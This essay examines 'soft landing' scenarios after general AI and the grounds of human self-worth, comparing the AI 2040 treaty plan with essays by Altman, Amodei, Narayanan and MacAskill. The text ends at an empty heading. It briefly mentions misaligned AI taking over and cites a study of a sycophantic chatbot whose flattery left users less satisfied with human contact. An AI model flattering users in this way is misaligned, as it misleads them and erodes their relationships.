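# Soft landings after the arrival of general AI, and what would let people keep a sense of self-worth

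## What is a soft landing, and what is self-worth?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a soft landing is a transition in which people stay safe, have enough to live on, run their own lives and still have grounds to think well of themselves as machines come to outperform them at most tasks. Self-worth is a person's sense of having value. The two are linked because many people draw much of their self-worth from paid work and skill, and AI may come to do most paid work better than they can.

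General AI, often shortened to AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best people at almost every task. The threshold for general AI is unclear because it depends on whom the machine has to match. *A Medium Scenario*, a forum post from 2025, counts OpenAI's GPT-5 model as general AI on the weaker definitions because it could match an average person who spent an hour answering nearly any written question. People who compare it with the cleverest humans would not count it. The post also concedes that GPT-5 did badly on long tasks.

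By December 2026, long tasks were much less of an obstacle. The strongest models worked as agents with little supervision and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is only one kind of intellectual work, so whether general AI had arrived still depended on how one defined it.

### What writers mean by a soft landing

"Soft landing" has no single agreed definition. Economists use it for an economy that slows down without falling into recession, and writing about AI keeps some of that sense. Kelley and Inteligencia (2026) look for a transition without systemic collapse in *The Micro-Enterprise Explosion*, one of a series of "AI Soft Landing" scenarios on a business blog. That is a low bar, because a society can avoid collapse and still be a miserable place to live.

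Westenberg (2026), in *A soft-landing manual for the second gilded age*, wants more than that. Westenberg points out that the economy also found an equilibrium after the Industrial Revolution, and that for several decades it included child labour in textile mills and a life expectancy of around 25 in Manchester. Westenberg's roadmap for 2025 to 2035 starts with a guaranteed minimum income and adds public services for everyone, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, publicly funded AI, and democratic oversight of the algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or a job. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) briefly describes a similar outcome, with a shorter working week, a basic income, and more jobs that consist of dealing with other people, before turning to the ways things could fail.

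Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* doesn't use the phrase "soft landing", but proposes a related idea called "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Viatopia is an intermediate stage, so it leaves open questions that a utopia would have to settle. The essay borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests equivalents for a whole society, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. These examples, which the essay calls provisional, leave out self-respect, which Rawls counted among the primary goods and argued that just institutions must support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains.

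The omission is fairly typical. Writing on good transitions has a lot to offer on safety, money and political control, and touches on self-worth mostly in passing. A fuller definition has four conditions:

- People are safe from war, from other catastrophes and from AI that has slipped out of human control.
- They have an income, or goods and services in its place, whether or not anyone will hire them.
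- They have control over their own lives, including a real say in the decisions they share with others.
- They have grounds for self-worth.

The fourth condition requires that people have grounds for thinking well of themselves. A pill that made everyone feel very good about themselves would not meet it, because the feeling would have no basis. The condition does not require that everyone actually think well of themselves, which no society has ever achieved.

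People can have safety, income and control, the first three conditions, and still lack the fourth, self-worth. Suppose a translator lives in a peaceful country that pays every citizen a comfortable income. She votes, chooses where to live and spends her days as she likes. AI now translates better than she ever did, and publishers no longer ring her. Nobody has wronged her, but when she asks herself what she is good for, she cannot find an answer she believes. Her neighbour, in the same position, may find several. The example doesn't show how often people in this position lose their self-worth, which is an empirical question. People can also have self-worth when the other conditions are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers who study oppression have described how people preserve or restore their self-respect in the face of it.

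### Self-esteem and two kinds of self-respect

Experts who write about AI disagree on whether self-worth will be a problem, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Work Quake*, a 2026 set of expert essays from Imagining the Digital Future, introduces its subject as worry over people's self-worth, which it treats as the same thing as their "meaning" in life. In it, Stephen Downes, of the National Research Council of Canada, argues that self-worth "won't be a problem", because people adapt and those who grow up surrounded by AI will find new ways to be effective. Michael Wollowski asks where jobless people will turn for self-worth, and suggests spiritual practice, other cultures and friendship. James Hutson, of Lindenwood University, estimates that about 30% of people see AI as a crisis of identity, purpose and social value as well as a threat to jobs. Downes may well be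 right about children who grow up with AI, but his argument offers little help to a fifty-year-old whose trade has just disappeared.

Self-worth is best treated as an umbrella term for three things. Authors use different labels for them, and Isserow (2023) regrets that the literature has no unified terminology, but the distinctions are familiar.

Psychologists measure self-esteem, which is how favourably people judge themselves. It can rest on anything they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of telling good jokes, winning a sports competition and being a successful thug. People need not care whether their favourable judgement of themselves is justified.

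The other two come from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's 1977 paper "Two Kinds of Respect". Darwall wanted to explain how all persons can be entitled to respect, as moralists held, when people also think that a person can deserve respect or fail to deserve it. His solution, as Lingle summarises it in *Rethinking Respect*, is that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight in deciding how to act. Someone who respects a neighbour's rights treats them as a limit on what he may do, whatever he thinks of the neighbour. Appraisal respect is a positive appraisal of a person, or of the excellences of that person's character. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it.

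People can hold both attitudes toward themselves. Recognition self-respect is regarding oneself as a person with equal standing, whatever one's abilities. *What's a Woman Worth?* includes in it an unwillingness to tolerate violations of one's rights, and servility is one opposite of recognition self-respect. Appraisal self-respect is thinking well of oneself for one's character or accomplishments.

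The words "or accomplishments" stretch Darwall's idea somewhat. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, appraisal respect concerns the moral quality of someone's character and conduct, so pride in a skill would be closer to self-esteem. Lingle's example is respecting someone as a philosopher, which clearly includes ability. The wider sense suits the subject better because character and ability are hard to separate in practice. The translator's skill, for example, also reflected twenty years of patience and of refusing to hand in sloppy work.

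None of the three is the same as happiness. A man can enjoy his days and still think himself worthless, and a woman having a miserable year can be sure that she is behaving well. Meaning in life is harder to separate. Fischer notes in *Being Proud and Feeling Proud* that some philosophers have treated the question of whether a life has meaning as one of whether it is a proper source of pride, and on that view meaning and appraisal self-respect overlap a good deal. But meaning concerns whether a life, or something in it, is significant, while self-worth concerns whether the person has value, so a nurse can be certain that her work matters and still think poorly of herself.

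### Which of these a more capable machine threatens

Better machines can directly weaken appraisal self-respect, at least where it rests on accomplishment. If the translator thought well of herself because few people could do what she did, a program that does it better for almost no money removes part of the reason. Self-respect that rests on character is less vulnerable, because the program doesn't make her less honest or patient, though people may need her patience less often.

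Recognition self-respect has a different basis, which Immanuel Kant called dignity. He held that every person has dignity regardless of usefulness or merit, and that nobody can lose it. Kant rejected the view of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that a man's worth is his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". If Hobbes was right, AI that does a person's work for pennies lowers that person's worth to pennies. Kant allowed that a human being, seen merely as one animal among others, has a price that depends on usefulness. But on his view, a cleverer machine does not change anyone's equal standing as a person.

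AI can change how people are treated, and through that whether they keep believing in their standing. Rawls thought people's access to self-respect depends heavily on institutions: on political rights and liberties, the resources people have for pursuing their plans, associations in which others affirm those plans, and what institutions convey about citizens' relative worth. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes might come to treat them as a cost. This threat is indirect but could still be large. It has a different remedy from a direct threat, because a law or a benefits office can treat people as equals however good the machines become.

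Two things complicate this distinction. First, some recognition self-respect belongs to a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the self-respecting chef, rabbi and mother, and a machine that ends a role removes that basis for self-respect even if everyone remains polite. Second, Lingle argues against Darwall that respecting someone must involve more than appraising them favourably, because we can do that while being completely indifferent to them. For Lingle, to respect a person is to value her perspective and be inclined to take it up. Lingle writes about respect for other people, but the argument has an uncomfortable consequence for experts. Colleagues could still believe that a translator is superb but stop asking what she thinks because they ask the machine. She would then have lost their respect on Lingle's account, though not on Darwall's.

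### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes described an early form of the problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a depression. He calculated that capital growing by 2% a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and noted that technical efficiency was improving as well. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and that the economic problem might be solved or nearly so if there were no important wars and not much population growth. He introduced "technological unemployment" as the name of a new disease, but expected it to be a temporary phase of maladjustment.

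Keynes did not think this would simply make people happy. He argued that the struggle for subsistence had shaped human impulses from the beginning, and that its end would deprive mankind of its "traditional purpose". He thought of the readjustment "with dread", and wondered whether to expect a general nervous breakdown. He proposed the fifteen-hour week in response to this worry, as a way of spreading the remaining work thinly, since for ages to come "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". Readers often mistake it for an estimate of how much labour production would still require. Sharing out the work would only postpone the problem, but Keynes expected people to learn eventually to live well at leisure. He added that it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had stopped being reasonable to do so for oneself.

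Keynes's evidence was thin. He relied on impressions of two groups whose wealth had taken away their customary tasks, the idle rich and the wives of well-to-do men. The wives are a poor test of leisure itself, because few married women then had any other occupation open to them in practice. Only about 10% of married women in Britain were in the labour force. His remarks on the rich are more useful. He thought the ones who had failed were those with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties", so the lack of ties may have mattered more than the lack of work.

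Keynes's forecast for output has held up well, but his forecast for hours was far off, as Crafts (2021) showed for Britain in *The 15-Hour Week*. By 2011, real output per person there was a little over five times its 1931 level, while men's working hours had fallen from 2,500 a year to 1,840, against the 780 that a fifteen-hour week implies. In the United States, the full-time week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and about 39 by 1970, then stopped shrinking. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, attributes the halt chiefly to inequality. The median American family's real income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3% a year after that, so he argues that most families never received the gains that Keynes expected them to take as leisure. Friedman also considers whether people kept working because jobs had become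 more pleasant, or because work had become a source of identity and company, but he doubts that such gradual changes explain so abrupt a halt. The timing favours his explanation, at least for America.

Crafts measures free time over whole lifetimes. A twenty-year-old British man in 1931 could expect 4.7 years of retirement, and his counterpart in 2011 could expect 16.4, mostly because people live longer. Expected lifetime hours outside paid work, including housework, rose by 58%. Crafts estimates that Keynes, using the life tables of his day, would have predicted 53%. The free time did arrive, but most of the increase came in retirement, and the need to save for retirement helped to keep the working week long.

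That means Keynes's fear about purpose has never been properly tested among people of working age. He also did not imagine what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, in which people run out of useful work, or deep redundancy, in which human effort no longer serves any practical end. Retirement is the closest thing to a large trial of life without work, and retired people report no general breakdown. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015 that Crafts cites, average life satisfaction was about 7.8 out of 10 at ages 65 and 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But most of those people had worked for decades and had reached an age when nobody expected them to keep working, and a life satisfaction question does not measure self-worth.

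## Which soft landings have been proposed, and what must go right in each?

Keynes thought people would have a century to get used to not being needed. Most people who now write about superintelligence expect that time to be years or a few decades, and they disagree about whether anyone can slow its development. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

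The most detailed plan for a soft landing is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* instead describes what its six authors would like governments to do, which they call Plan A. They don't expect governments to adopt the plan, and they forecast only what would happen if governments did. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

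### How the treaty works

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the American president proposes international cooperation in 2029 and China accepts. Chinese leaders have been worrying about job loss, rogue AI, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

Each government expects the other to cheat, so the agreement has to work without trust. They count chips because training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised ones, in data centres with conspicuous power supplies. Software is harder to track because people can copy it across borders in seconds. The governments begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. Within a year, they account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's total computing power. Each side also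 sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the first year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

The inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, because all new training stops during that first year while companies go on running existing models for their customers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists some ways to check that nobody is training a model in secret. Data centres can log their chips' activity for later audits, inspectors can re-run a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust, and outside measurements of power draw and bandwidth can help identify the kind of work. It helps if a method doesn't expose code or training data, which companies and governments want to keep secret.

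Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever they lack confidence in its safety. Companies publish almost all their AI research, though what customers do with AI stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries are free to catch up with the leaders. The fourth principle is that progress should be reversible. If the deal broke down after years of building chips, the race would resume with far more computing power than before and run even faster. To prevent this, China puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, China would destroy its centres before America and Canada could seize them, and the United States would likewise destroy its centres in Mongolia before they could be seized. The proposal's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

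In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the governments stop making it more capable. They use the pause to work on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. By 2040 regulators trust the results enough to loosen the limits and begin a handover to AI that many readers of the plan think comes too soon.

### Jobs, incomes and days under Plan A

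Plan A slows the invention of smarter AI but lets companies run many more copies of the AI they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026) that factories could double the number of AI workers once or twice a year by making more chips and robots. Once those workers outnumbered people, the whole economy would grow roughly as fast as the number of AI workers. In the scenario, real output grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments later cap growth at about one doubling a year. In the project's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s.

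Most job losses in the scenario come late and happen very fast. AI and robots do about 20% of all labour, weighted by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. According to Hamamoto, 52% of Americans still have jobs in 2033, not far below the roughly 60% of American adults who worked in the mid-2020s. By 2038 only 17% do. 80,000 Hours gives a lower figure, 8% in 2036–37. Parts of the scenario have changed since July, which may explain the difference. Either way, at least two-thirds of the people who still had jobs in 2033 lose them within five years.

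In the scenario, a citizen's dividend funded by permit fees for computing power and robots replaces people's wages. It starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035 and $10 million by 2040, all in 2025 dollars. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, gives different figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*: $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The scenario's writers are unsure of the numbers and confident only that AI would transform the economy. Their price forecasts matter as much as the dividend. Manufactured goods become very cheap, but land becomes more expensive because nobody can make more of it, so even millionaires would have to outbid each other for a house by the sea.

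The scenario would give Americans much larger dividends than people in most other countries. Adults outside the United States and China would get an average of $1,200 a year at first, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, and $9,000 in 2035, according to Hamamoto. An American's dividend would therefore be about 38 times theirs in 2032 and about 110 times in 2035. The authors call this gap a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair.

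When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Kokotajlo what it would be like to live through 2036 and 2037, he described new apartment blocks built by robots and prices so low that everyone felt incredibly wealthy. He expected today's political factions to break up and regroup around different disputes, and new ideologies to replace many of the old ones. Rodriguez asked whether people would experience these changes as positive, and he said no. He expected them to be "very bewildering and scary". He thought things could turn out well with the right policies, but did not say how people without jobs would spend their days.

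That gap is serious because the ten-year delay applies to superintelligence, not to unemployment. Most American workers in the scenario lose their jobs to AI that is about as good as a top human expert, several years before anything smarter exists. A translator can lose her work to a machine that merely matches her, if it charges pennies. Plan A deals at length with safety and income. It also tries to protect people's political power, because Kokotajlo fears that governments will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". But it leaves people to find their own grounds for self-worth when nearly everyone around them is doing the same.

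### Would rivals keep such a deal?

Plan A depends most on two rival governments signing the agreement and then honouring it for more than a decade. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts both. The deal would attract China because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. Inspectors can find out whether a state has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep following the rule as technology and leaders change. Friedman also thinks that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He points out that Plan A's authors see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years.

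Kokotajlo replies that governments can change their minds very quickly when frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union were practically enemies until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, and then they planned a war together. His team has run about 100 war games, in which players acting for two rival countries have quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, usually too late. He sees three separate risks that give governments a reason to want a deal: losing control of AI, losing power to whoever commands it, and a third world war. A government might sign even if it accepts only one of these reasons.

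War games are weak evidence, since the players don't have to face voters or generals afterwards. Fear is a much better explanation of why governments might sign than of why they would still comply in the eighth year, when the fear had faded and one of them had fallen behind. Friedman is more convincing on this point. Another critic, Richard Ngo, thinks domestic politics will matter more than the race with China. Kokotajlo partly concedes this, and now says it might have been better for the United States to regulate its own companies first and approach China afterwards.

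Critics have objected at least as much to the economics. James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously but finds 50% growth in a year absurd. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the projections are too optimistic but not crazy, and argues that the plan would still work if growth were much slower. The treaty probably would, but the dividend might not, because it depends on output growing as fast as jobs disappear. If AI took most of the jobs while the economy grew by 5% a year, Americans would face the unemployment expected under Plan A without receiving the million dollars.

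Some critics think Plan A takes too much risk with AI. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, expects people who study alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway, and he would prefer a complete shutdown. Plan A expresses sympathy for this view but predicts that a shutdown would collapse into another race within a decade or so. Others fear that controls on chips would lead to a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules would mainly cover chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

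The AI Futures Project called Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" when announcing it. Five of Plan A's authors put the chance that anything like it happens at between 3% and 15%, and the chance of an all-out race at between 25% and 50%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

### Trusting people to adapt

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes that the take-off has already started and will feel less strange than it sounds. He argues that exponential progress looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but is one smooth curve. He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, while people still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He does not call for a treaty or a pause.

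Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will go. He thinks the world will get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never have afforded before, and that a new social contract will emerge piece by piece. He answers the worry about self-worth by imagining a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would think modern office jobs were fake and that well-fed people were just playing games to amuse themselves. Altman hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

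The farmer is right about how odd modern jobs would look, but he misses that somebody pays the office worker because a client needs the work and no machine will do it as well for less. If AI could do any new job better and more cheaply than a person, employers would have little reason to hire a person for it. Altman replies that people are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care much about machines. That may well protect actors, priests and football players, but it is much less clear that it protects people who prepare tax returns.

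The Industrial Revolution, which he offers as a good precedent, also only partly supports his case. People did find new work, but many who lived through the change did badly out of it, as Westenberg's examples from the textile mills show.

Altman's picture depends on who ends up controlling the machines. *AI 2040* argues that even if the companies succeeded at alignment, a tiny group of people, or a single person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Altman's programme has two steps: solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. The second step describes the right result but doesn't explain why a leading company would give up its lead. Benzinga reports that OpenAI was offering the American government a 5% stake in the company, and that Altman has proposed giving everyone a small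 share of AI-generated wealth. Both would be real transfers, but neither would give the recipients control of the company.

### Meaning without economic value

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave more thought to purpose. In his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten. He wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI and share the benefits with countries that joined it. The essay predates most of what AI agents can now do, but its closing passage on work and meaning is still one of the few in which the head of an AI company addresses the subject directly.

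Amodei thinks a task probably keeps its meaning even if an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much faster. He believes meaning comes mostly from relationships. People who want accomplishment could still spend years on something very hard, as they do now when they found a company or try to become film actors.

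Amodei is right that people don't have to be the best at something to find it meaningful, but being of no use is a different matter. A village doctor knows that there are better doctors in the city, and it doesn't trouble her because her patients need her. Amodei partly concedes this when he notes that people who are not the best can still contribute today, and may draw meaning from the economic value they produce. His examples are also mostly things he does on days off from running a large company, and a free day feels different to someone whose days are all free. His case for long, difficult projects survives this objection. They could support appraisal self-respect, because finishing one takes patience and nerve whether or not anybody needed the result.

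Amodei found the economic question harder than the question of meaning. For a while, he argued, people would do the 10% of a job that AI couldn't, which would make them more productive. In the long run, he expected AI to become so cheap and capable that this would no longer hold. He thought a universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, and he didn't claim to know the rest.

### Can one company slow things down?

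In September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hamamoto reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the American government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

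In December the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The gain is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and its competitors have not stopped.

Ten years, the delay that Plan A aims for, is more than a thousand times as long. Eli Lifland, one of the authors of *AI 2040*, has compared the options more systematically by estimating how long the world would have between AI that can automate programming and AI that could seize control. Hamamoto sets out his estimates, which he describes as rough:

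| What slows AI down | Time available | Chance that no misaligned AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (an all-out race) | About 1 year | 25% |
| The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| American regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| A verified treaty and open research (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% |

In the second row, the one of most interest to Anthropic, Lifland estimates that slowing down gains a leading company only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 15 percentage points. How the company uses its lead presumably matters more than how long the delay lasts. A pause spent on better security and alignment could be worth much more than three days.

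The treaty also doesn't exist yet, and all these estimates come from people who advocate it. A company can pause immediately. If a pause by Anthropic raised the chance of a ten-year treaty by just one-tenth of a percentage point, that would add almost four days of expected delay, more than the pause's direct effect. It could also lower the chance, if politicians concluded that the companies were already handling the problem. A delay of three days or six weeks would make no difference to a worker deciding whether to retrain.

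### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks society already has ways of slowing AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it. He defends the comparison in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. Although he calls AI "normal", he puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because inventing something, turning it into products and getting people to reorganise their work around it are separate stages.

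If he is right, people keep earning wages, but their jobs change a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. In the keynote, he looks forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. This is the only one of the five proposals in which most people are still needed as workers.

This soft landing relies on adoption staying slow even as AI improves. It may not stay slow, because in Kokotajlo's account of the race, AI companies are automating their own jobs first. A laboratory that uses AI to do AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. And if the resulting AI could do the work of managers and engineers, it could also do much of the reorganising. Narayanan says he takes seriously the possibility that self-improving AI might end this pattern of slow adoption, but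 he isn't very worried about it. He also thinks people have some choice about what happens, and he urges AI researchers to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to about the AI that already exists. Kokotajlo thinks that if progress stopped today, the next 20 years would bring a change about as large as the one the internet brought, which is roughly the kind of change Narayanan has in mind. They disagree about AI that can do everything a top expert can.

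Some people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. Narayanan warns that if AI turns out to amplify human skill, they will have wasted the best years in history for building it. But someone who spends those years on skills that AI then replaces could end up with neither a wage nor savings. Still, skill has an advantage over money, because a person can take pride in having mastered something difficult even if the market stops paying for it.

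Even if AI adoption takes 30 years on average, the change can be sudden for individual workers. A publisher could drop all its translators in one afternoon. Slow adoption helps people who have not yet chosen a trade much more than those halfway through one.

### Keeping good futures within reach

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on viatopia, notes that Amodei has described the benefits of AI at greater length than any other company leader, but thinks a list of benefits falls far short of a vision of society. He doesn't offer a finished vision himself and thinks trying would be a mistake, because past utopias mostly look dystopian now and ours would probably look abhorrent to our descendants. He also rejects fixing the most urgent problem and then the next, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, because superintelligence would bring too many huge problems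 at once and people would need a way to decide which to tackle first.

His alternative is viatopia, which he defines as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of something worthless would qualify. Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of a "great future". If a "great future" meant a best feasible outcome and every other outcome were worth nothing, Plan A would fall slightly short. Other outcomes would presumably be worth something, so it might qualify. Nobody can measure these quantities that precisely, so the definition is more useful for describing a goal than for testing whether a society meets it.

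MacAskill's proposal assumes that people can recognise a good position without knowing where they want to end up. His analogy is a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that an education will keep options open. He would have society keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. One reader of the essay replied that "we" can't agree on anything of significance, and that hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because several of MacAskill's conditions are meant for people who disagree. He also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of many communities that each pursue their own vision and let members leave.

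Another reader asked whether a safe superintelligence wouldn't be far better than people at working out how to live. If so, even reflection would stop being a job that only people can do. MacAskill suggests in a footnote that the amount of machine thinking might make the period of reflection quite short. But he also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so one could hold that a good future reached by a bad process, such as a benevolent dictator's seizure of power, is not near-best. On that view, people's part in the decision could matter for its own sake, even if a machine would decide much better. That would give them a role, and some grounds for self-worth, that doesn't depend on outperforming machines.

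### The five proposals compared

The table uses Amodei's 2024 essay for everything except speed, where his view has since changed.

| Proposal | Speed | Who controls AI | Source of income | Role left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*: Plan A | Superintelligence in 2040, with most jobs gone a few years earlier | Governments that regulate their own companies and inspect one another, until the handover | A citizen's dividend | Politics and choosing AI's values; daily occupation left open |
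| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Very fast, with no pause | Companies at first, then as many people as possible | New jobs, and policies that governments have yet to devise | Work that people prefer other people to do; family, games and creativity |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* and later essays | Decades of science in five to ten years; since 2026, a deliberately slower pace | Companies and a coalition of democracies | Jobs that AI can't fully do, then perhaps a basic income with other measures | Relationships and difficult projects of their own choosing |
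| Narayanan, AI as normal technology | Decades, because adoption is slow | The people and institutions that use it | Mostly wages | Directing, checking and working with AI |
| MacAskill, viatopia | Whatever pace keeps good futures possible | No single group that could fix the future for everyone | Material abundance, with no set way of sharing it | Reflecting on values and deciding where society should go |

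## What does a person's sense of self-worth depend on?

All five proposals leave people something to do, whether politics, family, difficult projects or checking the work of machines. Whether any of these could replace a lost trade depends on the basis of self-worth, which psychologists disagree about. Most of their evidence concerns self-esteem, because a short questionnaire can measure it. The translator from the first section, who lost her work to AI but not her income, is a good test case. Suppose she also has a family who love her.

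### Acceptance by other people

In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, the psychologist Mark Leary describes self-esteem as a gauge of how much other people value a person's company. On his sociometer theory, humans evolved this gauge because they needed a group to survive. A snub lowers self-esteem, which feels bad and prompts the person to repair the relationship. Leary thinks this explains why a failure that everybody knows about hurts more than a private one. If self-esteem depended only on a person's own judgment, it shouldn't matter whether other people knew about the failure.

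Haupt and Leary (1997) told 114 students that if they worked with a group, they might lose their place in it, either at random or by a vote of the members. The mere possibility of a vote lowered their self-esteem. In similar experiments, losing a place by chance did not lower people's self-esteem. If publishers dropped the translator because they disliked her, Leary would expect her self-esteem to fall. It is less obvious what he should expect if they dropped every translator at once. *Personality moderators of reactions to interpersonal rejection* (Nezlek, Kowalski and colleagues, 1997) found that people who were already depressed or had low self-esteem reacted more strongly to rejection.

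The pooled evidence is mixed on whether rejection lowers self-esteem. *On Being Rejected*, a meta-analysis of 88 studies, found that it does, by 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But Blackhart, Nelson and colleagues (2009) reviewed 192 studies in *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem* and found that rejected people had about the same self-esteem as neutral control groups, while acceptance raised it. Both could be right, because the difference between rejected and accepted people includes the boost from acceptance.

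Relationships have a small but fairly dependable effect on self-esteem over months and years. *The Link between Self-Esteem and Social Relationships* (Harris and Orth, 2020) combined 48 samples with 46,231 people. People whose relationships were one standard deviation better than average later had self-esteem about 0.08 standard deviations higher than their earlier self-esteem would predict. Self-esteem predicted later relationships equally well, so a person who loses confidence may withdraw from friends and then lose more confidence.

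If Leary is right, the translator should mostly be fine as long as the people around her still value her. In *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues (2016) argue for a less reassuring rival theory, that self-esteem also tracks status, meaning the respect and admiration that society gives a person. People can like someone without admiring her. In two large surveys, the correlations consistently fitted this "hierometer" theory and gave Leary's sociometer theory only mixed support, though surveys taken at one moment can't show causation. Leary's later versions of his theory cover being valued for any reason, including competence, which makes the theory harder to refute and less useful for predicting what happens to someone who is loved but no longer admired.

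An AI's approval probably does little for a person's self-worth, though it can make them feel understood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which users of a flattering chatbot felt that it understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of a neutral chatbot. They also became less satisfied with their human interactions. But feeling understood is not the same as self-esteem. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people had slightly lower self-esteem after friendly chats with an AI than after keeping a journal. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared a bad judgement less after receiving support from AI than from a person, so an AI's good opinion probably matters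 less to them too.

### What people stake themselves on

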